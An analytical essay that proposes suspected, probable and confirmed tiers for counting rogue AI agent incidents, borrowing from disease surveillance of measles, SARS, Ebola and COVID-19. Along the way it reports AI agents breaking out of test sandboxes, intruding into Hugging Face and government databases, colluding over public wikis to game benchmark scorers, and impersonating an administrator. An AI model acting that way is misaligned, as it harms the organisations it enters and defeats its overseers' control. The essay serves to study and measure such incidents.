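# Case definitions for rogue AI agents: suspected, probable and confirmed tiers

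## What a case definition does, and what a rogue AI agent is

A case definition is a fixed set of criteria for deciding whether a report counts as a case, and with how much certainty. Public health agencies write them for diseases. When a health department hears of a child with a fever and a rash, it compares the child's symptoms, contacts and test results with the case definition for measles, then records a suspected, probable or confirmed case, or no case. The same method could work for rogue AI agents, which are, loosely, AI systems that act outside the control of the people responsible for them. Nobody appears to have published a three-tier definition for such agents, so the one below is a proposal that no agency or company has endorsed.

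Events in September 2026 showed why a case definition is needed. Early that month, four researchers described how thousands of agents, apparently OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. Within hours, volunteers began looking for more such sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reported that one group had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including the wiki of a high-school chemistry class. Nolan's (2026) *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* gave a different number, and *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known*, a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, gave "more than 10". These figures are all minimums, so they don't contradict one another, but they can't be compared because the people counting had no agreed rule for what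 to count. Most of the sites they found had only a handful of posts, and the volunteers could read these but usually couldn't tell who was running the agents. Two careful people could disagree about whether to count a page with three odd messages and no known operator, and so publish different totals.

### Surveillance and diagnosis

In public health, surveillance means continuously collecting and counting reports of disease across a population. *Lesson 1* of an introductory epidemiology course by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) explains why surveillance needs a standard case definition. If everyone applies the same criteria, every case is equivalent, no matter when or where it occurred or who identified it. Suppose a county records more cases of listeriosis, a bacterial infection, in 2000 than in 1999. The rise is probably real if the same definition was used in both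 years, but it might only reflect a change of doctors if each doctor used their own.

A doctor making a diagnosis, by contrast, wants to know what is wrong with one patient and may use any evidence that helps, including evidence that no other clinic could collect. CDC therefore warns that its surveillance definitions are not meant for diagnosing patients or deciding what they need. According to a 1990 CDC report, a physician with additional information may diagnose a disease even though the patient does not meet the surveillance definition. That patient is treated but not counted, and neither the doctor nor the health department has made a mistake. Conversely, someone with a drug allergy and a fever can be recorded as a suspected case of measles. Public health officials accept some wrong answers about individuals so that they can compare totals.

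The same division of labour would apply to AI agents. An engineer investigating a strange process on her company's servers is in the doctor's position. She may have access that outsiders lack, and she may be certain of her answer long before the evidence meets any published criteria. Someone compiling a national or worldwide count needs rules that strangers can apply to reports of very uneven quality. The 1990 report also says that officials should not use surveillance definitions as the sole criteria for starting public health action, and the same advice applies to AI agents. A company that sees its agent attacking someone else's server should cut the agent off at once, whatever tier the report later receives.

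Readers of the resulting numbers easily forget this. Brown (2022) complains in *Biases in COVID-19 Case and Death Definitions* that news media presented unadjusted surveillance counts as true cases during the pandemic. The paper is a polemic, and its wider argument about lockdowns is open to dispute, but the complaint would apply equally to a headline reading "14 rogue AI sites".

### Evidence and tiers

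Disease definitions use three kinds of evidence. Clinical criteria cover what a doctor can observe or a patient can describe, such as a rash or a headache. Laboratory criteria are test results, such as isolating a virus from a sample. Epidemiological criteria concern where the patient has been and with whom. The most useful of these is an epidemiological link, a documented connection to a known case or source. Contact with somebody who has or had the disease is the standard example in CDC's *Definition of Terms Used in Case Classification*.

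The US measles definition of 1996, which CDC uses for teaching, combines all three:

| Tier | What the 1996 measles definition required |
|---|---|
| Suspected | Any illness with fever and a rash |
| Probable | A rash for three days or more, a temperature of at least 38.3°C, and a cough, runny nose or conjunctivitis; no useful test result and no link to a confirmed case |
| Confirmed | A positive laboratory result, or the full set of symptoms together with a link to a confirmed case |

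There are two routes into the top tier. A laboratory result is enough by itself, even for a patient without the full set of symptoms. Without a laboratory result, the symptoms and the link have to appear together. (The version is a historical one. CDC's *Measles / Rubeola* (2013) dropped the suspected tier, because the agency no longer took reports of suspect cases.)

For AI agents, the starting point is a sighting, which is a report, not yet graded, that someone may have seen a rogue agent. On September 2, 2026, the security writer Bruce Schneier published a good example in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026). It was an email whose sender claimed to be "an autonomous AI agent". The email alone is only a sighting, because a person could have written that claim, as could an agent doing exactly what its owner had asked.

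Suspected, probable and confirmed are three tiers of certainty that a report is a true case. A suspected case passes a deliberately loose first test. In a probable case, the observed behaviour fits the description well and no better explanation has turned up, but the decisive evidence is missing. A confirmed case has that evidence. For agents, the nearest equivalent of a laboratory result will usually be developer records: the logs, reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working through a task), account data and model identifiers held by the company that built or hosts the model. Unlike a measles laboratory, that company may have a stake in the result, because the agent that misbehaved may be its own. When Reuters asked OpenAI how many sites its agents had used to communicate, the company did not directly answer.

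A tier is a provisional grade. A patient may be classed as a suspected or probable case until laboratory results arrive, and then as either a confirmed case or, in CDC's phrase, "not a case". A discarded report is a sighting that somebody investigated and found not to be a case. The World Health Organization's *Vaccine-Preventable Diseases Surveillance Standards* (2018) allow health workers to discard a suspected measles case on any of four grounds: a negative test on an adequate sample, a link to an outbreak of something else, proof of another cause, or symptoms that don't meet the clinical description. Each ground takes some work to establish, so a sighting that nobody has investigated is still open. A compiler who drops it loses a report without learning whether it was a case.

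Some reports never leave the lower tiers. In a large outbreak, officials may decide that testing every patient with the right symptoms and a history of exposure would be wasteful, so those patients remain suspected or probable cases. Reports about agents will often stay in the lower tiers because no one outside the company can see the records.

### How a count goes wrong

Some definitions are loose on purpose. CDC's lesson defines a suspected case of rubella as "any generalized rash illness of acute onset", which covers practically every case of rubella but also measles, chickenpox and allergic reactions to drugs. This definition has high sensitivity, meaning it counts a large share of true cases. Investigators trying to trace the source of a *Salmonella* outbreak would rather study only people with a positive test, since anyone else with diarrhoea may have caught something different. Their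 definition has high specificity, meaning it correctly leaves out a large share of non-cases. Loosening a definition generally raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Tiers ease this trade-off because one system can keep a loose suspected tier for early warning and a strict confirmed tier for research.

Readers of a published total usually want to know what share of the counted cases are real. This share, the positive predictive value, depends on how common the condition is as well as on how good the definition is. WHO describes the effect in countries that have nearly eliminated measles, where true cases have become so rare that false positives make up a growing share of all positive antibody tests, even though the test hasn't changed. The same problem can affect any count of rare AI events. If no self-sustaining rogue agent exists anywhere, every report that meets a definition of one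 will be a false positive, however carefully the criteria are written.

Ascertainment is the share of true events that anyone notices and reports, before anyone applies a definition. Epidemiologists sometimes speak of the sensitivity of a whole surveillance system, which mixes ascertainment with the sensitivity of the definition. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control's handbook, *Data quality monitoring and surveillance system evaluation* (Brazil, Ciancio and colleagues, 2014), covers under-ascertainment and underreporting in one chapter and the measurement of sensitivity, specificity and predictive value in another. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better wording can improve a definition's sensitivity, but it does nothing for events that never reach the person counting. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*,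 notes that the agents spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public pages. Until an outsider found and reported those pages, the public count would have been zero under any definition.

### What an agent is, and when it is rogue

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a second program, often called a harness, connects it to tools and runs it in a loop. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Newport calls this loop "Ask → Act → Report". The harness prompts the model for the next step, carries it out (by opening a web page or running a command, for example), and reports the result to the model before prompting it again. The loop may run for minutes or days. Newport considers it negligent of companies to leave one running for days with hacking tools and no monitoring. He may well be right, but a case definition can record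 that an event happened without settling who was at fault.

Autonomy here means choosing and carrying out actions without a human directing each step. Every useful agent has some autonomy, including those that book meetings and fix software without trouble, so autonomy alone can't make an agent rogue. The word "rogue" has been used for two rather different situations.

The first is unauthorised agent activity, in which an AI agent acts outside the limits set by its developer or operator while still running on computers they control and pay for. The wiki episode fits this description. According to Willison, the agents had web access for a research benchmark, worked out that they could edit public wikis, and used them to collaborate on the test, which no one had intended. Their developer still supplied the computers and could have switched the agents off.

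The second is a self-sustaining rogue agent, an AI agent that runs without human direction, pays for or takes its own computing power, and survives attempts to stop it. Self-funding means obtaining the money or computing power an agent needs to keep running, without an owner who supplies it. Persistence means continuing to run, or starting again, after a session ends or someone tries to shut the agent down. Other software can have one or both of these properties without being a rogue agent. A trading program can earn more than its server costs while its owner supervises it and collects the profit. A forgotten script can restart itself every night for years on a company's account. A computer worm takes other people's computing power and resists removal, but it only follows fixed instructions. An agent belongs in this category only if it has autonomy as well as self-funding and persistence.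 Its developer could not end the problem by closing an account.

News coverage has tended to conflate the two situations. Miner (2026), in *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories*, sorts the year's headlines into agents exploiting weaknesses in their containment, a misconfigured evaluation, a failure of trust between an agent and its host computer, and a controlled study using a decoy. None of these categories requires an agent that supports itself.

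By late 2026 there was plenty of evidence of unauthorised agent activity, but there seems to be no documented example of a self-sustaining rogue agent. In August the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that two models under test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organizations". Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* adds that the activity included attempts to trick people into putting malware into an open-source project. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, wrote on October 9 that agents had already broken into systems and escaped their own containment, but that "full escape", the type in his classification closest to a self-sustaining agent, remained hypothetical. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*,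 published on December 3, gives no reason to revise that, describing the summer's events as agents breaking out of evaluations and reaching real systems.

Verma's main argument, however, is that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what AI systems can do. If so, the lack of a known example is weaker evidence than it seems that no such agents exist, because poor detection is especially likely to miss agents that survive by hiding. Anyone drafting a definition for self-sustaining agents is therefore writing it before the first known case, and has to accept that the confirmed count may stay at zero for some time.

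### Certainty and harm

The tiers grade how sure anyone can be that a report is a true case, not how harmful the case is. The agents' messages on public websites did not amount to hacking, and The Express Tribune called them in some respects closer to spam. OpenAI was comparing harm when it told Reuters that it had found nothing else "matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face", the AI model hosting company that its agents had breached. With good enough records, a few pointless wiki posts and a serious break-in could both be confirmed cases of unauthorised agent activity.

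An alarming story can also belong in the lowest tier. If an anonymous post described an agent emptying a hospital's bank accounts, and nothing else supported it, the report would be suspected at most. Investigators might still look into it immediately because of the possible damage, much as health officials want to hear at once about anyone with symptoms of plague. Whoever keeps the count should record that damage in a separate column from the tier.

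## How disease surveillance builds its tiers

When WHO published case definitions for severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) on March 16, 2003, the disease was spreading between countries, but scientists had not yet identified the coronavirus that causes it, and no laboratory could test for it. The definitions, which the Indian magazine Frontline reprinted, had a suspect tier and a probable tier but no confirmed one. Laboratories had tests by the time WHO wrote its definitions for Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19 in 2020, but many patients were never tested, so those definitions also had to rely on symptoms and known contacts.

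### SARS: two tiers and no test

A suspect case of SARS had to meet four conditions. The patient had come to a doctor after February 1, 2003, had a fever above 38°C, and had at least one respiratory symptom, such as a cough. In the ten days before falling ill, the patient had also been in close contact with someone diagnosed with SARS or travelled to an area where it was spreading. Fever and a cough fit influenza just as well, so the exposure condition was the main way to tell the two diseases apart.

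A suspect SARS case became probable if a chest X-ray showed pneumonia or respiratory distress syndrome. People who had died of an unexplained respiratory illness could be classified separately, based on the autopsy. Pneumonia is some evidence of SARS, but it also shows that the patient is badly ill, so someone with a mild infection could not be classified as probable however sure the doctors were. The US tiers had the same flaw. In late May 2003, CDC had recorded 290 suspect and 65 probable cases, and it described the probable ones as "more severe illnesses". Because the tiers graded severity and certainty together, nobody could tell from those totals how many of the 355 people were likely to have SARS.

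SARS tests became available in spring 2003, and CDC's *Updated Interim Surveillance Case Definition for Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS)* (2003) added laboratory criteria on April 29. But a positive result did not necessarily move a patient up a tier. In one version from that year, CDC classed a patient with severe illness and a known exposure as probable whether the laboratory result was "confirmed, negative, or undetermined", and the result was a separate label. Alabama Department of Public Health's *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome-associated Coronavirus (SARS) Disease* defines a probable case as one that meets none of the laboratory criteria, which rules out the probable cases with positive tests that CDC's version allowed.

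### Ebola: tiers that end in a test

WHO (2014) issued interim definitions for Ebola and the related Marburg virus on August 9, 2014. The Ebola rules for use during an outbreak were these:

| Category | Rule |
|---|---|
| Suspected | Sudden high fever AND contact with a case or with a sick or dead animal; OR sudden high fever AND at least three of ten listed symptoms; OR unexplained bleeding; OR sudden unexplained death |
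| Probable | A suspected case AND evaluation by a clinician; OR a suspected case who has died AND from whom nobody could take a specimen AND who had a link to a confirmed case |
| Confirmed | A suspected or probable case AND a positive laboratory result |
| Non-case | A suspected or probable case AND a negative laboratory result |

Three of the four ways to qualify as a suspected case require no known exposure. WHO notes that timely specimens let laboratories reclassify suspected and probable cases as confirmed cases or non-cases. The probable tier is therefore mostly for people who have not been tested. Someone buried before a health worker could take a sample stays in that tier permanently.

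The clinician's route is badly written because WHO did not specify what the clinician had to find, so a patient whom a doctor examined and thought had malaria would still become a probable case. WHO seems to have dropped this route in new guidance of October 9, 2026. According to the simplified table in Bhyllabus l'énigme's *Satu Kasus Suspek Sudah Cukup untuk Bertindak* (2026), an Indonesian blog post about the guidance, a probable case is now a suspected case with no laboratory result and an epidemiological link to a confirmed case or to a chain of transmission that includes one.

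### Finding patients and counting them

WHO's 2014 document gives different rules to different groups. Village volunteers look for an "alert", which is a fever that does not respond to the usual treatments, any sign of bleeding, or any sudden death. Mobile teams and health centres apply the suspected definition, and only hospitals and surveillance teams use the probable and confirmed ones. A rule for finding patients ought to be loose, because missing a case does more harm than raising a false alert. A false alert wastes a surveillance team's visit, but when a volunteer misses a real case, the patient's relatives may catch the virus while nursing him or preparing his body for burial.

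The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) set an even lower threshold for a 2026 outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, which causes a form of Ebola disease. Its *Ebola disease interim case definition for reporting in the EU/EEA* classifies anyone who has a headache and was in an affected area during the previous 21 days as a "person under investigation". However, countries report only confirmed cases at the European level. To confirm a case, a laboratory must either isolate the virus, or detect its genetic material and then verify the finding by sequencing or a second assay.

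Suspected and confirmed case counts can differ widely during an outbreak. On May 27, the Democratic Republic of the Congo had 906 suspected Ebola cases and 125 confirmed ones, and about 19% of the samples analysed by then had tested positive (WHO, 2026). WHO (2026) also searched for signs of Ebola elsewhere, and between May 18 and August 28 it picked up 76 signals in 23 countries and territories. Investigators ruled out 70 of them. A case count with 92% of its entries wrong would be useless, but the search worked well because it found six real Ebola events. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) accordingly asked the affected countries to keep a register of alerts, with the status of each investigation, separate from the list of suspected, probable and confirmed cases.

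WHO's 2014 case definition for Ebola is stricter when no outbreak is under way than during one. Outside an outbreak, a suspected case must have both a fever that resists treatment and at least one sign of bleeding. Ebola is so rare at those times that almost everyone who met a looser definition would have malaria or another common illness.

### Why a link can stand in for a test

An epidemiological link, like an outbreak, changes how likely the disease was before anyone looked at the symptoms. In terms of odds, the rule is:

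odds after the evidence = odds before it × how much more common the evidence is in people with the disease than in people without it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a set of symptoms is ten times as common in people with Ebola as in everyone else. In a district where one person in 1,000 has Ebola, someone with those symptoms has only about a 1% chance of having it. Now suppose that one in five people who share a house with a confirmed patient becomes infected. For someone in that group, the odds of infection start at 1 to 4, and the same symptoms raise them to 10 to 4, which is a probability of about 71% without any laboratory test.

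This only works if "contact" is clearly defined. A footnote to the SARS definitions in a Bibliotheca Alexandrina lecture limits close contact to having cared for or lived with a patient, or having touched the patient's respiratory secretions or body fluids. For Ebola, WHO's list includes sleeping in the same household and touching the body at a funeral, both within 21 days, the longest usual incubation period. Under the UK guidance *Epidemiological case definitions for Ebola disease and Marburg disease* (2025), someone who had no contact with a potential source in the 21 days before falling ill is neither a possible nor a probable case.

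The tier of the linked case also matters. In the 2014 Ebola rules, contact with a suspected case can help make someone suspected, but a link counts towards probable status only if it is to a confirmed case. The SARS version summarised in Medical Algorithms' *2003 WHO Criteria for the Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS)* had no such requirement, and contact with one suspected case counted as exposure for the next. A single patient with misdiagnosed influenza could have led to a whole cluster of people being recorded as suspected SARS cases. ECDC's 2026 definition has some of the same risk, because close contact with a probable case can make another person probable.

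Requiring a link can also do harm. *Coronavirus Disease Case Definitions, Diagnostic Testing Criteria, and Surveillance in 25 Countries* (Suthar, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) describes several patients in Nottingham, England, early in the COVID-19 pandemic who had typical symptoms but did not qualify for a test because they had neither travelled nor met anyone known to be infected. When researchers later sequenced stored samples, they found that most of these patients had caught the virus locally, so the exposure requirement had hidden local spread. In a tier meant for finding cases, it is safer to make exposure one of several ways to qualify, as the Ebola rules do, than to require it of everyone, as the SARS definition did in March 2003.

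### When a negative test discards a case

WHO's 2014 non-case rule is harder to apply than it looks because, in the first days of Ebola, the blood may contain too little virus for a test to detect. ECDC therefore keeps people in isolation after a negative result on blood drawn less than 72 hours after symptoms began, and asks for a second test on a sample taken after that point. WHO's *Diagnostic testing for Ebola and Marburg virus diseases* (2024) also treats early negatives as a special case.

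Ruling out SARS took longer, because patients can take weeks to produce antibodies. CDC accepted antibodies as proof of infection even during the acute illness, but accepted their absence as a negative result only in blood taken more than 21 days after symptoms began. It classified patients with incomplete tests as "undetermined", the same label it gave patients who had not been tested.

How much a negative result should count also depends on the other evidence. Suppose an early test misses 40% of infections and never gives a false positive. For the household contact in the example above, a negative result lowers the probability of infection from 71% to 50%, which is still too high to discard the case. For the person with the same symptoms and no known contact, it lowers the probability from 1% to about 0.4%. A health department could sensibly drop the second report and keep the first open.

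### COVID-19 and its national versions

WHO's COVID-19 definition of August 7, 2020 used all of these devices. A suspected case needed both symptoms and an epidemiological criterion, such as living in an area where the virus was spreading, although a patient in hospital with a severe acute respiratory illness qualified without the epidemiological criterion. A probable case was a person with symptoms who had had contact with a probable or confirmed case, a suspected case with chest imaging typical of the disease, or a person with a recent, otherwise unexplained loss of smell or taste. An unexplained death after respiratory distress also counted as probable if the person had had such contact.

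WHO's March 2020 definition of a confirmed COVID-19 case, which Brown quotes, required only a positive laboratory test, "irrespective of clinical signs and symptoms". Some medical experts objected that this confused infection with disease. Under WHO's 2014 Ebola definitions, by contrast, a person without symptoms could not be a confirmed case because they could not first be a suspected one. The Ebola definitions also included a "non-case" category, which WHO did not provide for COVID-19.

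National governments then wrote their own versions, as WHO had invited them to do. Suthar and colleagues, all at CDC, studied the 25 countries with the most reported cases on October 1, 2020, which accounted for about 85% of the world's total. They collected the definitions in force on January 1, 2021, mostly from government websites, and asked people working on the response in Iran, Iraq and Israel for those countries' definitions. They split each definition into diagnostic, clinical and epidemiological parts and compared these with WHO's.

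Of the countries studied, 92% departed from WHO's definitions in some way. For suspected cases, 14 countries combined symptoms with epidemiological criteria, as WHO did, while ten relied on symptoms alone. Israel had no official definition of a suspected case and treated people as suspected cases if mobile phone data placed them near a confirmed case. The United States used laboratory evidence, such as a positive antibody test, and required no symptoms. A suspected case in the US and one in a country that relied on symptoms could therefore have met entirely different criteria.

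The researchers found no probable tier in nine of the 25 countries. An untested man with a fever whose wife had confirmed COVID-19 might be a probable case in one country and at most a suspected case in another. If both countries published combined totals of confirmed and probable cases, he would be counted in only one of them.

Definitions of a confirmed case were the most alike, but 32% of the countries still included non-laboratory criteria, which can make the count smaller or larger. Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Turkey required a person to both meet the suspected definition and test positive, which makes the confirmed tier smaller. A country that accepts either symptoms or a positive test makes it larger. Suthar and colleagues also report that all 25 countries required a diagnostic test for confirmation and that six countries confirmed cases "exclusively" on a loss of taste or smell, which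 cannot both be true. The 32% is best taken as the share of countries that mentioned other evidence, and it does not establish how many would confirm a case without a test.

The 92% is the share of countries with any departure, large or small, and India and Pakistan may have departed only by continuing to use WHO's March 2020 version. Some countries that appear to lack a probable definition may have an unpublished one. The researchers relied on Google Translate for several documents, and they studied written policy, which local officials may not have followed. They also did not regrade any patients, so they could not measure the effect on any country's total.

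During the SARS outbreak, the Netherlands had nine suspected cases and no probable ones under its own definitions. When researchers applied WHO's latest definition to all the Dutch reports, they counted 21 suspected cases and two probable ones, more than doubling the total. A country's count can also jump when it changes its own definition. China's rose by more than 15,000 in a day in February 2020, when it began to include clinically diagnosed cases.

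COVID-19 totals would not have been comparable even with identical case definitions, because countries had different rules about whom to test. Nine of the 25 countries tested only people with symptoms, eight also tested people without symptoms if they had a known exposure, and eight required neither symptoms nor exposure. *Review of Burden, Clinical Definitions, and Management of COVID-19 Cases* (McArthur, Sakthivel and colleagues, 2020) cites early estimates that 40–80% of people who tested positive had no symptoms. If those estimates were even roughly right, a country that tested only people with symptoms would have missed a large share of its infections. Anyone comparing two countries' counts therefore needs to know their testing rules as well as their case definitions, and would do best to compare only confirmed cases.

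### What any tiered definition needs

A case definition has to specify the evidence it accepts. Seven of the 25 countries required a positive test for COVID-19 without specifying which kind, so readers couldn't tell whether those countries' totals included results from rapid antigen tests, which miss more infections than PCR does. A definition for AI agents that required only "developer records" would be just as vague.

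A case definition must also state how its criteria combine. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *National Case Definitions for the SARS Outbreak Period* (2003) joins the symptoms, the X-ray evidence and the laboratory evidence with capitalised ANDs. Given a plain list, one hospital might have required all three and another only one.

Some evidence will always be missing, so a case definition needs a rule for handling the gaps. Under WHO's March 2020 definition for COVID-19, a suspected case became probable if the test was inconclusive or could not be done. By August, a suspected case needed supporting evidence to become probable, such as known contact with a case or a scan that suggested the disease. The August rule is the better model because the March rule moved people up a tier for lack of evidence. A country could therefore add probable cases by running out of tests.

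Finally, each version needs a number or a date, and a note of what has changed. WHO's 2014 Ebola definitions carry the code WHO/EVD/CaseDef/14.1. CDC's *Revisions to the Interim U.S Case Definition for Severe Acute Respiratory Syndromes* (2003), dated June 4, opens by stating its one change, that illness in travellers to Singapore had to begin by June 14 to count. Small edits like this can change who counts as a case. WHO moved the starting date for SARS from February 1, 2003 back to November 1, 2002, to include earlier pneumonia cases in China. A patient who fell ill and saw a doctor in December 2002 could not be a case under the March definition, but could be one under the later version without any new evidence.

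## Deciding what counts as one case

Anyone drafting a case definition for AI agents has to fix its target, the condition it is supposed to pick out, and its unit of counting before writing any criteria. The experts who objected that WHO's COVID-19 definition confused infection with disease were disputing its target. They had no reason to dispute the unit, because one case of COVID-19 is one person. AI agents have no obvious unit, because a developer can run hundreds of copies of an agent at once, and these can attack one company together or a dozen websites separately. Unless the target and unit are fixed, two people could apply the same criteria to the same events and publish totals with one hundreds of times larger than the other.

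### Choosing the target

Sourbut divides rogue activity into four types. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system, by technical means or by trickery. Breaking out means getting out of the environment in which a developer has tried to contain the agent. A full escape would put the agent beyond the developer's control altogether. Insider infiltration would involve an agent working against an organisation from within. Agents had already broken in and broken out when Sourbut wrote. Full escape and insider infiltration were still hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby".

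One event can involve more than one of Sourbut's types. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 broke out of OpenAI's test environment and then broke into another company. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the systems of outside organisations. Those models did not have to break out, because someone had left the test environment connected to the internet by mistake. Scientific American notes that agents in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, where staff had deliberately turned on internet access, did not break out of their sandboxes either. If someone compiling cases counted each type separately and added up the results, the Hugging Face intrusion would count twice and each of Anthropic's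 incidents once, so the types work better as labels on a case than as things to count.

Miner, who writes for school districts, sorts the same headlines by what failed. He argues that in three of his four stories the weak spot was in infrastructure that a district's technology office already governs. Sorting by cause helps someone who has to fix the weak spot, but it is less useful for counting because the cause of an incident is often the last thing anyone learns. Hugging Face knew that an agent was in its servers well before it knew whose agent it was or what had gone wrong at OpenAI. A compiler can grade a report much earlier if the definition depends on what the agent did.

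Sourbut's types are too narrow to be the whole target, however. The agents that posted on the German wiki had permission to use the web, and anyone could edit the wiki, so they can hardly be said to have broken out of or into anything. The draft definition therefore keeps two broader targets. The first, unauthorised agent activity, covers breaking in, breaking out, misuse of public sites, and most insider infiltration, since the organisation would still be paying for the computers. The second, self-sustaining rogue agents, covers full escape. The two totals should be reported separately, because readers could not tell from a combined total that one of them was zero.

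### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Several writers object to calling these agents rogue. The dispute goes back to July, when an article denied that OpenAI's models had gone "rogue" when they broke into Hugging Face, as Haggstrom recounts in *Going rogue*. In August, Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who said that such language "carries a lot of risk" because the agents in Anthropic's case were doing what people had told them to do. Glyn Moody argues in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) that the word is an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits clickbait headlines and obscures more important issues.

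Higgins (2026) gives the fullest argument against the term in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*. He writes that "rogue" implies an agent independently decided to do something prohibited. He was writing about the incidents OpenAI disclosed in September, in which its agents got into Australian and US government databases after failing to complete their tasks by ordinary means. As far as Higgins could tell, nobody had prohibited the agents from hacking, so calling them rogue moves the blame from the company to its software.

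Higgins's evidence that OpenAI had set no restrictions is weak. He infers it mainly from a post in which Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, mentioned a review of "our agents' use of internet access". In at least one other case there plainly was a restriction. IST describes an OpenAI model that was told to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but opened a public request on the code-sharing site GitHub. But Higgins is right about responsibility, because people were responsible for the three enabling conditions that IST found in all the incidents it studied: some safety classifiers were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and there was some route to the internet.

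A case definition can avoid the dispute by describing conduct and control. A health department can apply the criteria for measles, which include a rash and a fever, without deciding who should have vaccinated the child. Criteria for agents can likewise cover what the agent did, who had authorised it and who was able to stop it. Moody himself quotes an account that describes the conduct precisely and leaves the motive open, in which the wiki agents made a username that matched an administrator's except for one Cyrillic letter, "for unknown reasons".

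IST's list of warning signs mixes terms that describe conduct with terms that describe intent. An investigator can establish "unauthorized resource acquisition" from server logs and a list of permissions, but "scheming" requires a theory about what the system was aiming at. The criteria should include only terms that describe conduct.

Anthropic's incidents show why authorisation needs its own rule. Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access and was given no limits on what it could touch, so in a sense it followed its instructions. But the three organisations had not agreed to give it access, and Anthropic had not meant it to enter their systems. Under the draft definition, an operator's silence about other people's systems does not count as permission, but an order does. If a criminal tells an agent to break into a bank and it obeys, the event is misuse by the criminal,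 not unauthorised agent activity. The definition does not need the word "rogue", which can remain a loose name for the subject.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Even after the target is fixed, the choice of unit can greatly change the total. On September 9 Moody counted "three major incidents" of agents evading containment. On September 26 Axios reported, in a passage that Higgins quotes, that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating "tens of thousands of incidents" of problematic behaviour by their models. The counts differ partly because the companies knew things that outsiders didn't, and partly because the threshold for what was problematic was lower. But Moody also counted whole events, each of which involved many agents and actions.

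The best-documented of those events is the Hugging Face intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed it to "an autonomous AI agent system" running on an unknown model. Five days later, Hugging Face and OpenAI jointly named the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. On July 27, Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The company had recovered 17,613 actions, which it groups into roughly 6,280 clusters. They run from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13, about four and a half days. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains that the agents spent only the last two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face. They worked first from an outside code sandbox and entered the company's production systems on July 11. Hugging Face cut off their access on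 July 13.

In a passage from *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, reposted by skybrian, Hugging Face described a single agent "driven by a combination of OpenAI models". A month later, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) put the number at about 700. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had spent six days at OpenAI examining its records. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. Some of the tasks were impossible, which neither OpenAI nor the benchmark's developers had intended. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a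 week. The 700 of them that took part in the attack were mostly looking for clues to how the benchmark's automated scorer worked, because they had been trying to trick it into passing them.

In many of their reasoning traces, the agents described the attack as out of scope, so Higgins's claim that nobody had set any limits does not hold here. The headcounts are estimates, because the investigators' data did not capture all of the activity and they relied on AI agents they call "often-unreliable" for much of the work of reading more than a thousand very long transcripts.

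### Six possible units

The same intrusion produces very different totals depending on the unit:

| Unit | Cases in the July intrusion | What could change the number |
|---|---|---|
| Running copy | About 700 | About 1,200 if using the message board is enough |
| Set of model weights | 2 | More if each update during training makes a new set |
| Coordinated group | 1 | More if teams or smaller message boards count separately |
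| Operation | 1 | 2 if events since May belong to the same story |
| Affected site | 1 | 2 if the outside sandbox counts |
| News event | About 5 | One for each major announcement between July 16 and August 26 |

Outsiders usually can't count running copies, meaning agents each working through one task, although a copy looks like the natural equivalent of a patient. Hugging Face had the full log of the attack on its own servers and still described one agent, and Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, had expected to find that only a few were involved. A count of copies would have jumped from one to 700 when OpenAI opened its records, with no change in what had happened. A single event could also dominate the count. Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs, and the AI Security Institute found out-of-scope actions in ten runs. Adding these to the 700 copies at Hugging Face would make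 that one intrusion about 98% of the total.

Counting each action as a case would be even worse, because published counts of actions can differ for the same tests. For the AI Security Institute's tests, Scientific American reports 19 out-of-scope actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, while IST reports 17, 15 of them by Mythos 5.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and every copy of the model runs on the same set. Counting by weights gives two cases for Hugging Face, even though about 95% of the agents came from the unreleased model, according to Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*. But GPT-5.6 Sol also misbehaved in the AI Security Institute's tests, and Mythos 5 misbehaved both there and in Anthropic's. All these events together involved only five models. Under this unit, a second intrusion by GPT-5.6 Sol next year would not add to the total. Each round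 of training also changes the weights, so a model still in training has no fixed set to count.

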